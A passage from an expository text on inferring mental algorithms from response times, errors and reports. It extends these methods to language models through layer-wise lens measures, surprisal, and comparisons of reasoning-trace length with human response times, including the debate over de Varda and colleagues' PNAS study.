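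Phillips and Lewis adopt the working hypothesis that all speakers of a language assemble sentences by the same procedure. People build sentences roughly from left to right in both speaking and listening, and find it very hard or impossible to read backwards. After misreading a sentence, they may return to the point where they went wrong and work forwards again. Phillips and Lewis admit that the evidence is limited. If they are right, a grammar describing this procedure could predict timing. Phillips, Gaston and Huang (2021), in *Theories All the Way Down*, repeat an earlier warning by Phillips and others that timing data are of limited use for choosing between theories that make no clear timing predictions.

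### Image scanning and the timing people expect

Inferring a procedure from response times is also risky when people have some control over how long they take. In an image-scanning experiment, people might memorise a map, imagine it, and concentrate on one place. They then shift their attention to another place and press a button when they get there. The farther apart the two places are on the map, the longer people take to press the button.

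The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn took this as evidence that mental images preserve distances in a spatial form. On this view, attention has to cross the part of the image between the two places, which takes longer when they are farther apart, so the increase in time comes from the mind's functional architecture.

Pylyshyn replies that the instructions do not make clear which task people are doing. They could be using a particular kind of mental representation to solve a problem, or they could be imagining what they would see if something really moved across the map. In the second case, they would try to reproduce the timing of the real event, so people who believe that longer journeys take longer would wait longer before pressing the button. Their response times would show what they believed and that they could produce intervals to match. Pylyshyn makes the same objection to experiments in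 which people imagine folding a piece of paper.

If people imagine movement at a constant speed, both explanations predict that time increases linearly with distance, so measuring that relationship more precisely will not help choose between them. Changing people's beliefs about the movement might help, since that would test whether the timing is cognitively penetrable.

An experimenter could also ask a question that requires the map but does not mention movement, such as whether the lighthouse is north of the harbour. If answers still took longer for places farther apart, Pylyshyn's explanation would look weak, because people would have no reason to act out a journey. If distance made no difference, we would know that people can use the remembered map without scanning it, but not why scanning takes longer over greater distances when they do scan.

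Pylyshyn's explanation is much less plausible for Sternberg's memory search. Few people would expect each extra digit to take 38 milliseconds, and it would be hard to add such a short delay on purpose.

### What reports and errors add

Thinking aloud can provide evidence about intermediate steps, but psychologists disagree about how reliable it is. Buller describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) in which people often failed to mention things that had clearly influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiments to other people and asked how they would probably have thought in that situation. These observers' predictions matched the participants' reports, even though the observers had not gone through the process. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants, like the observers, were relying on general beliefs about what influences people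 rather than observing their own thinking.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that this conclusion does not apply to deliberate thinking. People who are paying attention to a task keep traces of the process in short-term memory and can report them as they work. This distinction makes sense, because someone who explains why they preferred one thing to another has to identify a cause, whereas someone multiplying 24 by 13 aloud can say each partial result. Buller considers the dispute unresolved.

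Even accurate reports may leave out the elementary steps. Buller imagines someone who solves a logic problem and reports noticing that one rule applied to two lines of the proof, and then that another applied to the result. Noticing that a rule applies probably takes several smaller steps, and procedures with different numbers of those steps could lead to the same report.

Reports and response times are also difficult to check against each other. People can best report slow, deliberate thinking, but Buller notes that the time it takes varies greatly with distraction, fatigue and nervousness. He thinks timing is reliable only for automatic processes, which people generally cannot report, such as the comparison of two digits in 38 milliseconds. Reports may be more useful for dividing a long task into stages, which investigators can then study by other methods.

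Errors can reveal a procedure without timing data or self-reports. Brown and Burton studied subtraction mistakes this way, work that led to a model called BUGGY. A child who answers 35 to 42 − 17 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, but a child who borrows ten for the right-hand column and forgets to reduce the tens digit will also answer 35. Other problems can distinguish the two faulty procedures.

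| Problem | Correct answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows but forgets to reduce the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 − 17 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 43 − 17 | 26 | 34 | 36 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |

A child who answers 34 and 26 to the last two problems is probably taking the smaller digit from the larger. The answers are strong evidence for this rule because it predicts those exact errors. But the child would get the same answers working from left to right or from right to left, so an investigator would have to watch the order in which the child writes the digits to find out which.

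Buller cannot use errors to choose between theories because all the theories he considers produce the same ones. He acknowledges that actual theories are never so evenly matched, a point the psychologist Myra Smith had made to him, but answers that he is concerned with the logic of confirmation. In practice, errors can eliminate many candidates before timing is needed.

Some errors reveal how people represent information. In *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, Dawson describes research by R. Conrad (1964) on mistakes in remembering letters. The pattern of confusions suggested that people held the letters as sounds rather than visual shapes. Knowing this would help an investigator decide what a memory search compares.

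Dawson also compares how accurate people and models are on different problems. He trained perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks, to estimate the probability of a reward from combinations of cues. They did particularly badly when a low probability of reward depended on exactly one of two cues being present. People were also less accurate in the conditions where the networks did badly, and Dawson proposed perceptrons as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from subtraction errors, because a problem can be difficult for two systems for different reasons. We need a linking assumption to infer a procedure from accuracy, just as we do with response time.

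Chow (1994) argues that combining evidence in this way can be circular. In the approach he criticises, a theorist works out a person's procedure from what they say while thinking aloud, then judges a proposed algorithm by whether it matches that procedure. Chow objects that this uses the same data to build the theory and to test it, so the theory and the standard for judging it are not independent. He also argues that nothing justifies the standard, and that psychologists do not know what the mind's primitives are.

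The charge of circularity is fair if the investigator builds a model from one person's report and tests it only against that report, but not if the model also predicts the person's errors on new problems or another person's response times. Chow's point about primitives is harder to answer, because Pylyshyn himself admits that no test can show that an operation is primitive.

### Checks to make before inferring a procedure

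Before using response times as evidence for an algorithm, an investigator can make the following checks.

1. Write down the linking assumption before measuring anything, including whether any operations can happen at the same time.
2. Change something that should not affect the algorithm, such as the size of the print or the hand that presses the button. This may make every response slower or faster. If it also changes how response time varies between problems, find out why before drawing any conclusion about steps.
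3. Begin with pairs of problems in which the harder one should require all the steps of the easier one and some more. This makes it less likely that a difference in time comes from using faster or slower operations.
4. Estimate the operation times from a separate task, as with the postage programs, and do so for each person before calculating an average.
5. Ask people who have not done the task to predict how long each problem would take. If their predictions match the measured times, participants may have been producing the timing they expected. Repeat the experiment with instructions that do not encourage them to imagine an event taking place.
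6. If reports or errors helped to suggest the algorithm, test it on different problems and, where possible, on different people.
7. If a prediction fails, test the linking assumption separately before rejecting the algorithm. For the derivational theory of complexity, this would have meant finding independent evidence about whether listeners can carry out several grammatical operations at once.

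## Choosing what to measure in a language model

People usually take longer to solve harder problems, so their response times may track the number of steps they perform. A standard language model takes about the same time to produce a token whether the problem is easy or hard. An investigator who wants a resource profile for a model therefore has to measure something other than time per token, and needs a new linking assumption to relate that measure to the number of steps.

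### Why clock time fails

In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same layers, and each layer does the same multiplications and additions whatever the numbers are. Each parameter, a number set by training, is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 billion operations per token.

Attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, requires more computation as the text gets longer. If the model has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, attention takes about half a million operations for every earlier token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore adds about half a billion operations, less than 4 per cent of the 14 billion.

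Suppose two prompts, each ten tokens long, ask for 47 + 5 and 47 × 5. The model performs the same number of operations to produce the first token of each answer, even though most people would find the multiplication harder. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, 52 takes two passes and 235 takes three, so the multiplication answer takes about 50% longer. The extra time comes from the length of the answer, since the model would also need three passes to copy 235 from a prompt.

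Equal resource use does not show that the model adds and multiplies by the same algorithm. For a text of a given length, a forward pass is an unbranching series of operations that each use fixed resources, and Pylyshyn's collapse rule lets us count the series as a single operation. Two models could therefore perform quite different operations between their first and last layers and still be complexity equivalent. Resource use can distinguish their algorithms only if the number of passes varies.

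Some models vary the amount of computation they use per token. With early exit, the software ends a pass as soon as an intermediate layer gives a sufficiently confident prediction. Looped models run the same layers several times, and in some of them the number of rounds depends on the input. In both cases, an investigator can measure the computation used by counting layers or rounds. Expert routing divides part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. A pass therefore takes less computation than the total number of parameters suggests, but most such models use the same number of experts for every token, so the operation count stays the same.

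A constant number of operations doesn't guarantee a constant time either. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches, so the delay depends partly on how busy the server is and how long the other requests are. Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Predictable text then comes out faster because the large model accepts more of the draft. An investigator timing the output could find a clear relation between time and predictability that had nothing to do with the large model's algorithm, just as the arm of Pylyshyn's disk drive could mislead an observer.

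### Counting reasoning tokens

The length of a reasoning trace is the most direct replacement for time, because each token requires a forward pass. If a model adds two long numbers column by column and writes about the same amount for each column, the number of tokens will grow roughly in proportion to the number of columns. But the count also rises when the model repeats itself, checks an answer it already has, or writes in a wordy style.

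In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) consider response length an unreliable measure of effort. They tested eight variants of reasoning models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and calculated the correlation between length and accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

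This is a good reason not to treat length as a sign of quality, but it does not count against length as a measure of difficulty. The groups appear to combine responses to different questions. If so, the longest group would contain many responses to the hardest questions, where accuracy is bound to be low. People, too, are often both slow and inaccurate on hard problems.

The relation between time and accuracy can reverse when different people attempt the same kind of problem. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), people who took longer on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, were more likely to choose the right cards. Studies that relate time or trace length to accuracy, or trace length to human response times, therefore have to specify whether they are comparing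 problems or attempts.

### Finding the layer where an answer settles

A forward pass goes through every layer, but the answer may form at an earlier layer for one input than for another. Researchers look for this with a method called the logit lens. They take the list of numbers at an intermediate layer and apply the calculation that normally turns the last layer's list into token probabilities. A variant, the tuned lens, first adjusts the list with a correction trained for each layer.

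In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used the logit lens on 18 language models and two vision models. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much larger. At each layer, they divided the probability of the right answer by that of the wrong answer and took the logarithm, which is positive when the right answer is more probable.

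Suppose these values are −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 at the five layers of a small model. Springfield takes the lead at layer 4 and keeps it, so the "time to decision" is 4. The "change of mind" score is 2, because Chicago's lead peaked at 2 and had disappeared by the last layer. If Chicago had still been ahead by 0.5 at the last layer, the score would have been 1.5.

Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern in the tests of gender bias and logical arguments. The pattern also depended on the model. On the questions about capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B typically had the tempting city ahead in its middle layers and the capital ahead later. Throughout their layers, the smallest model, GPT-2, kept the tempting city ahead and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, kept the capital ahead.

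Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. They asked 56 people to type the capitals and recorded every keystroke, including backspaces, and asked another 41 to choose between two cities. They also reused data from an experiment in which 108 people moved a mouse to the correct category for an animal, such as "mammal" for a whale. For each human measure, they tested whether adding a layer-based measure improved a prediction made from probabilities at the model's last layer.

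Many of these additions helped, but many combinations of model and measure explained almost none of the variation between items. Larger models were not consistently better at predicting the human data. With 14 layer-based measures and 20 models, an investigator could easily find a good match by chance, so it would be safer to pick one measure in advance and test it on new problems. Even a reliable match would not show that people and models take the same steps. Hu and colleagues compared overall summaries of the two processes and did not try to match them moment by moment.

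*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary reading by following each word's surprisal from layer to layer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for unexpected words. Two words can have the same surprisal at the last layer but different surprisals at earlier layers, as in this invented example of a four-layer model.

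| Word | Before layer 1 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Settles late | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.78 |

Resolution depth is the average position of the changes, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end, with larger changes counting for more. The first word's surprisal changes by 6, 1, 1 and 0. The middles of the four layers are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so its resolution depth is

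(6 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625 + 0 × 0.875) / 8 = 0.22.

Riccio and Maturo used ten models and eight collections of English reading times, totalling 81,957 words. People read the words that a model resolved late, and the words just after them, more slowly than equally surprising words. Adding resolution depth to the statistical analysis raised the likelihood of each observed reading time by an average of only about 0.026 per cent, a third of the gain from adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones, the average gain was not distinguishable from zero.

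They also recalculated resolution depth with the layers in random order. The correct order did better in seven of the eight collections, a statistically significant difference. Layer order therefore seems to carry some information about reading, but too little to reliably improve predictions for a new collection.

Researchers can also use the whole list of numbers at a layer instead of reducing it to a single value. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), which covers five languages, reports that lists from the early layers of two models predicted measures of the first stages of reading, such as how long the eyes first rested on a word, better than surprisal did. Surprisal better predicted the total time spent on a word. A long list gives a statistical analysis many more ways to fit the data, so this comparison needs an untrained network as a control. Riccio and Maturo cite evidence that untrained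 networks can reproduce much of the fit from such lists.

Chen and colleagues use depth to measure effort over a whole reasoning trace. At each layer, they compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with those at the last layer. They call the generated token a deep-thinking token if the two sets of probabilities first become similar in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the proportion of these tokens in the response.

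The ratio had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy across five groups of responses, as before. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, but one of the exceptions was −0.657. Chen and colleagues did not compare the ratio with human times, and the generally positive correlation makes it a doubtful counterpart to them. If harder questions required more late changes, responses to them should have a higher ratio and lower accuracy, making the correlation negative. The ratio also depends on writing style. Words such as "and" often settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late, so a response with more explanation around the same calculation could have a lower ratio.

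None of these depth measures tracks time or resource use. If an answer settles at layer 20 of 32, the model still runs the other twelve layers. The measures show where a particular lens can decode the answer, which may not be where the model computes it.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, show how much this can depend on the model's design. They applied the logit lens to three models of similar size. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of likely words changed sharply at the last layer, but in Pythia they rose gradually. At an early layer, Pythia's top guesses for the end of one sentence were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's included "the" and "a". GPT-2 uses the same table to turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again, while Pythia uses separate tables. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this explains at least some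 of the difference. Pythia's early layers could contain information about the next word in a form that the lens cannot translate. Intervening on those layers could test whether later layers use that information.

### Whether surprisal is a resource

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word.

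A language model performs as many operations when it assigns a word a probability of 1/8 as when it assigns 1/2, so surprisal does not measure any resource the model uses. It may still measure how much work a human reader does. John Hale and Roger Levy developed the theory that a word becomes harder for people to process as its surprisal grows, and one version holds that surprisal measures the work of revising expectations about the sentence. In tests of this theory, the model is used to estimate the probabilities.

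Surprisal also depends only on a model's outputs, not on how its layers compute them. Comparing surprisal with human reading times can therefore show at most weak equivalence, because the comparison includes no measure of the model's processing.

The same is true of the margin between possible answers. Lampinen and colleagues measured how far ahead a model's most probable answer was of the next one, after correcting for how likely each answer was in general. They compared the margins of five models with people's average response times on three kinds of logic problem. On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people responded faster where the models' margins were larger. They also responded faster where margins were larger when judging whether short arguments were valid, although that result was only just statistically significant. Both relations remained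 after controlling for accuracy and for whether the conclusion was believable. The researchers found no such relation on the third kind of problem, the Wason task.

The model's margin may be linked to a person's response time because the person gathers evidence until one answer is far enough ahead, which takes longer when two answers are close. The margin gives this theory about the person a starting value, but it doesn't show that the model gathers evidence in the same way.

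### What reading times show

Surprisal makes a definite prediction about reading times if each extra bit always adds the same number of milliseconds, which is the linear transform that Pylyshyn allowed between profiles. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) tested whether this relationship holds where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as at "are" in "The lawyer that helped the mayor are organized".

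The researchers used 16 sets of sentences, each about a particular grammatical construction, and collected choice times from thirty people for each item. Participants built each sentence by choosing between two possible next words. At the critical points, the wrong option was a made-up word, so the right choice was clear even when the sentence was ungrammatical. The researchers compared the choice times with surprisal from four models, including GPT-2.

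People and models were about equally likely to show more difficulty with the ungrammatical version, but the models predicted a smaller slowdown than people showed. For GPT-2, each bit of surprisal corresponded to 12 milliseconds, so a word that was 5 bits more surprising in the ungrammatical version should have taken 60 milliseconds longer. On average, the human slowdown exceeded GPT-2's prediction by 95 milliseconds and the other models' predictions by 107 to 126 milliseconds.

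Wilcox and colleagues then used the other parts of the sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit added, and applied that estimate to the critical points. The average error was 163 milliseconds for grammatical versions and 244 for ungrammatical ones, so a single multiplier did not fit both. They calculated that GPT-2's predictions would mostly fall within the range of the human data if each bit added about four times as many milliseconds. But using that larger multiplier only at ungrammatical points would abandon the claim that every bit adds the same amount of time. They thought a theory based on surprisal might still hold if the probabilities came from a reader who considered fewer possible structures for the sentence.

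These models are old, but newer and better ones do not necessarily fit people more closely. Researchers have found several times that a model's surprisal matches reading times less well once the model becomes very good at predicting the next word. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that ordinary reading depends mainly on simple statistics about short sequences of words. A bigram model, for example, estimates a word's probability from only the word before it, and a trigram model uses the two words before it.

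They expect this because readers' eyes move so quickly from word to word. They estimate that a reader who spends 250 milliseconds on a word begins preparing to leave it within 450 milliseconds of first looking at the previous word. By then, the brain is probably still activating what it knows about the previous word and has not fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. Predictions that influence eye movements must therefore often rely on an incomplete understanding of the context.

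Michaelov and Levy first calculated surprisal from word counts in six very large collections of text and compared it with the time people spent on each of 2,449 words in 55 short passages. Single-word frequencies and bigrams gave the highest correlations, and the correlation fell steadily as the sequences grew to three, four and five words. They then examined neural models saved at different stages of training, and repeated the analysis with more models and with 43,251 words from a novel.

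The models whose surprisal was most like that of bigrams or trigrams also fitted reading times best. The correlation between resemblance to bigrams and fit to reading times ranged from 0.967 to 0.993 across three families of models and both sets of texts, when reading time was measured from first looking at a word to first leaving it. Because these figures relate one set of correlations to another, they show that resemblance and fit rise and fall together from model to model. They do not show that bigrams explain nearly all of the variation in reading times.

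Michaelov and Levy accept that connections longer than a bigram also affect reading, and they note that more powerful models better predict some other measures of language processing. Their result still makes it hard to infer what procedure a reader uses. A computer can find a bigram probability by looking up a pair of words in a table, while a partly trained transformer can reach a similar value through many layers of calculation. If both fit the reading times, we cannot tell from the fit which is closer to what a reader does.

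Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with surprisal. They had three models predict the last words of 3,085 sentences that people had also completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but the lens gave very different pictures of how those probabilities developed. Supporters of the theory see it as an advantage that surprisal depends only on the word and its context, not on how anyone represents the sentence. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that a researcher who takes surprisal values from a particular model has chosen a way of computing them, usually without defending the choice.

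Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A researcher can test whether predictable words are easier to read without considering how a model represents a sentence, but finding out how people arrive at their predictions requires evidence that depends on those representations.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a popular set of reading times. The original release attached each time to a word one position away from the correct one. Researchers used these data for years and often reported good fits with surprisal. Those fits are worrying if surprisal is meant to measure the effort spent on the current word, because the times belonged to a different word. Difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next, which may partly explain the fits. But then the analysis needs to explain when the effort occurs as well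 as how much there is.

### Linking a model's quantities to human times

In *The potential*, Shah and Varma (2025) review the assumptions researchers make when they use language models as theories of human thinking. They warn that many links between model and person are too distant. Surprisal and reading time, for example, are such different quantities that a correlation between them may not explain anything. They recommend testing each link separately for each task, because a link that works for reading may fail for arithmetic.

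Researchers also use similarity in place of time. People are slower to compare numbers that are close together, which is called the distance effect. To model it, some researchers predict a longer response when a model represents two numbers by more similar lists. Models reproduce the effect under this assumption. However, similarity translates into time only if the comparison process works more slowly on similar items, and researchers would still need to show that the model contains such a process.

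Some problems come from the input. A person reads "Nine" as one word, but some models split it into two tokens, so the researcher has to decide how to combine two values into one. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter how closely a model resembles people. Shah and Varma therefore recommend running several experiments on the same phenomenon and comparing models trained in different ways. They add that when a comparison fails, it is hard to tell whether the model or the link is at fault, as it was with the derivational theory of complexity.

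Shah and Varma consider it enough for a model to match the pattern of human performance, because they value prediction above explanation. That standard is sensible for predicting which problems people will find difficult. To establish strong equivalence, an investigator also has to rule out the main confound of the chosen measure.

| Measure | What it varies with | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Model size, length of text, hardware | Other users' requests and the server's software |
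| Operations in one forward pass | Model size and length of text | Differences in prompt length that look like differences in difficulty |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Number of forward passes before the answer | Wordiness, repetition and unnecessary checking |
| Layer at which the answer settles | How early the right answer takes a lasting lead | Whether the lens can read that model's early layers |
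| Resolution depth | Where along the layers a word's surprisal changes | Whether the lens can read that model's early layers |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Proportion of tokens that settle in the last layers | The mixture of ordinary words and calculations in the text |
| Surprisal | Probability of a word in its context | Different procedures that give the same probabilities |
| Margin between answers | How far the most probable answer is ahead of the next | Wording of the prompt and the answers |
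| Similarity of representations | How alike the model's lists of numbers are for two items | An assumed comparison process that the model may not contain |

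## Comparing reasoning length with human response times

The length of a model's reasoning trace is its closest counterpart to a person's response time. Andrea de Varda, Ferdinando D'Elia and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. Within six months, the journal also published three critical letters and a reply to each.

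### Seven tasks and two correlations

The main model in the study was DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make whatever earned a reward more likely. The reward depended on correct answers, not on resembling people. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the developers' account, reports that the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, although it sometimes reasons for too long about easy questions.

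An early version of the comparison covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covered seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one with problems written in digits and the other with problems written in words. The others were syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, is Ann taller than Cal?), intuitive judgements about causes in short stories, and puzzles that require finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later reused all but the grid puzzles, with the following numbers of problems and people.

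| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 144 | 58 |

De Varda's group compared the length of a model's reasoning traces with human response times, both within and across tasks. Within each task, the model tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, with a correlation that averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks. Across tasks, the correlation between each task's average trace length and average response time was 0.97. MIT News reported this second result as a match between the kinds of problem that require the most processing from reasoning models and the kinds that take people the most time.

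A correlation of 0.57 means one quantity accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, and it would be high for any two systems that were quick at arithmetic and slow at grid puzzles. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports within-task correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, but a later account gives only 0.27 for relational reasoning, so the lowest value may depend on the version of the analysis.

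The researchers concluded that reasoning models resemble people in which problems they solve and how much effort solving them takes. They also saw the results as a challenge to the view, defended by Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988, that human-like thinking requires a symbolic architecture, one that manipulates symbols according to rules.

### What a correlation of logarithms leaves open

These studies correlate the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of response time. Taking logarithms is sensible for quantities that range widely, because a few very long traces would otherwise dominate the result. But it makes the test weaker than Pylyshyn's comparison of profiles, which requires one quantity to be a linear transform of the other. The analysis below applies his condition to reasoning length and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

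Suppose a person's time T depends on the model's token count C according to

T = kC^β

where k and β are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives log T = log k + β log C. This is a straight line, so the correlation between the logarithms is exactly 1 whatever the exponent β is. With β = 1, ten times as many tokens go with ten times as much time. With β = 0.3, ten times as many tokens go with only twice as much time. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a line and leaves the slope of the line free.

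The next table compares one model with two imaginary people. The first person's response time doubles each time the model's trace becomes ten times longer. The second person takes 5 seconds plus one millisecond per token in the trace.

| | First person (seconds) | Second person (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with 100 tokens | 5 | 5.1 |
| Problem with 1,000 tokens | 10 | 6 |
| Problem with 10,000 tokens | 20 | 15 |
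| Correlation of logarithms | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Ratio of differences | 3 | 11 |

The last row divides the increase from the first problem to the third by the increase from the first to the second. For the token counts, this ratio is 9,900/900, or 11. The second person's times therefore match the model's token counts up to a linear transform, while the first person's are far from matching. The first person still has the higher correlation, because the second person's fixed 5 seconds bend the line on logarithmic scales. An investigator who chose between them by correlation would therefore pick the worse match.

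The published results do not show which of these people the real participants resemble. Hu and Wang plot the average time and average trace length for each task but do not list the values. They describe trace lengths as differing between tasks by orders of magnitude. Their graphs show seconds and tokens on separately scaled logarithmic axes, and the two curves run close together. The curves could look this similar even if one quantity varied a hundredfold and the other fivefold, because stretching one axis would hide the difference.

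The slope of the fitted line would be more informative than the correlation, but a fixed overhead, such as the time taken to read the question and press a key, makes the slope shallower even if every extra token adds the same amount of time. Researchers would have to estimate the overhead separately, perhaps from trials in which people read a problem and then press a key named on the screen. They could then look for one multiplier and one overhead that fit all the tasks.

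### Three objections and the replies

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the argument assumes causation but shows only correlation. If a model needs its reasoning tokens to solve a problem, changing how much it reasons should change how well it does. They tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote lengthy reasoning traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of a trace may reflect learned habits of wordiness rather than an adjustment to the problem's difficulty.

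De Varda's group replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with the main things that make a problem complex, such as the number of terms in a sum.

The long trace for 2 + 2 is a weak objection on its own. If a model writes 50 tokens of preamble for every problem, that overhead cancels when we compare differences in length between problems. The result on accuracy is more serious, but it has at least two explanations: the tokens may be useless, or the problems may be so easy that the model solves them at any setting. People almost never made mistakes in Sternberg's task either, and researchers still treated their response times as informative. To show that the tokens don't contribute to the answers, an experimenter would have to remove a large share of them and find that accuracy did not fall.

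Yueqing Hu raised a different worry in a letter published in April 2026. The words in a trace may influence the text that follows without describing the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict the effort of human thinking even if the trace is not faithful. They likened traces to the reports people give when they think aloud, which can also be inaccurate.

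This reply succeeds as a defence of the correlation, since the text could still be longer on problems that take more work even if it describes that work badly. But to support a claim about procedure, we would also need to divide the work into steps. If the text does not describe the computation, we cannot treat its sentences as the model's steps, and we have only a total for each problem with no independent way to divide it.

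Marin Dujmović objected to inferring similar mechanisms from similar profiles, using an analogy between a bird and a car. We can extend the analogy by timing both over several routes. Both would take longer on longer routes, and their times might correlate very closely, even though they move by different means. A route that winds up a hill would reveal the difference, because the car has to follow the road and the bird does not. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* also concedes that correlations between people and reasoning models do not establish any connection at the level of the algorithm. It examines whether harder decisions increase effort in both, using dilemmas about which online content to remove.

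De Varda's group did not dispute Dujmović's point. According to Hu and Wang, they defended the match as a robust phenomenon at the rational level, not the algorithmic level, and acknowledged that it needs more evidence. An explanation at the rational level describes how much effort would be worth spending, given the system's goal and the time and resources it would take. It does not specify which operations the system performs. For example, someone packing for a week away and someone packing a lorry both spend longer on awkward loads because the extra time is worthwhile, and we can say this without knowing how either of them packs.

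That is a much weaker claim than strong equivalence. It does not require complexity equivalence either, because two systems could both put more effort into harder problems but divide their effort in quite different proportions. It is also hard to reconcile with the original remark about symbolic architectures. If the data do not bear on the algorithm, we can hardly use them to decide whether people think by manipulating symbols. At most, they show that a system without built-in symbolic rules can produce a similar pattern of effort.

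### Changing the reasoning effort

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between reasoning length and human response times depends on how hard a model is told to think. They gave the six tasks to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at all three effort settings. More effort might improve the match if longer reasoning follows the structure of a problem more closely. Medium effort might give the best match if models think too little at low effort and too much at high effort. The setting might also make no difference.

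The effort setting had almost no effect on the correlation between reasoning length and human response times. The within-task correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, but within any one task they changed little between settings. The correlations across the six tasks were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 at low, medium and high effort.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two hypotheses. For the three pairs of settings, Hu and Wang obtained factors of 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42, meaning the results were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did. By convention, moderate evidence begins at a factor of three, so they classed all three results as inconclusive. Each test used only twelve pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks. They put more weight on how close the averages were.

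But the averages may be close because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The setting had a larger effect on tasks with longer traces, but the effect was still small compared with the differences between tasks. If three settings produce nearly the same trace lengths, those lengths will have nearly the same correlation with any set of human times. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their description of the method that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. In their discussion, however, they treat the weak effect as a finding about the models, namely that the setting puts an upper limit on reasoning and does not control its amount. Such a limit would not affect a model that has learned during training how much to write on each kind of problem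 and never reaches the limit.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A test would need a limit shorter than the length a model would otherwise choose. A model that had learned fixed lengths should then run out of room on the hardest problems first. Hu and Wang suggest more extreme limits for future work. Other models would also be better subjects. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 11 models at several levels of thinking on a new set of 820 problems. In several families, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the ability score by 0.6 to 0.9, on a scale where the top and bottom of the whole ranking were about 3 points apart. Their study has no human response times, so nobody knows whether such a large change in performance would disturb the match with people.

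The conclusion that Vankov's group drew from accuracy has the same weakness, because a setting that hardly changes the traces cannot show whether the model needs them.

### What makes a sum harder

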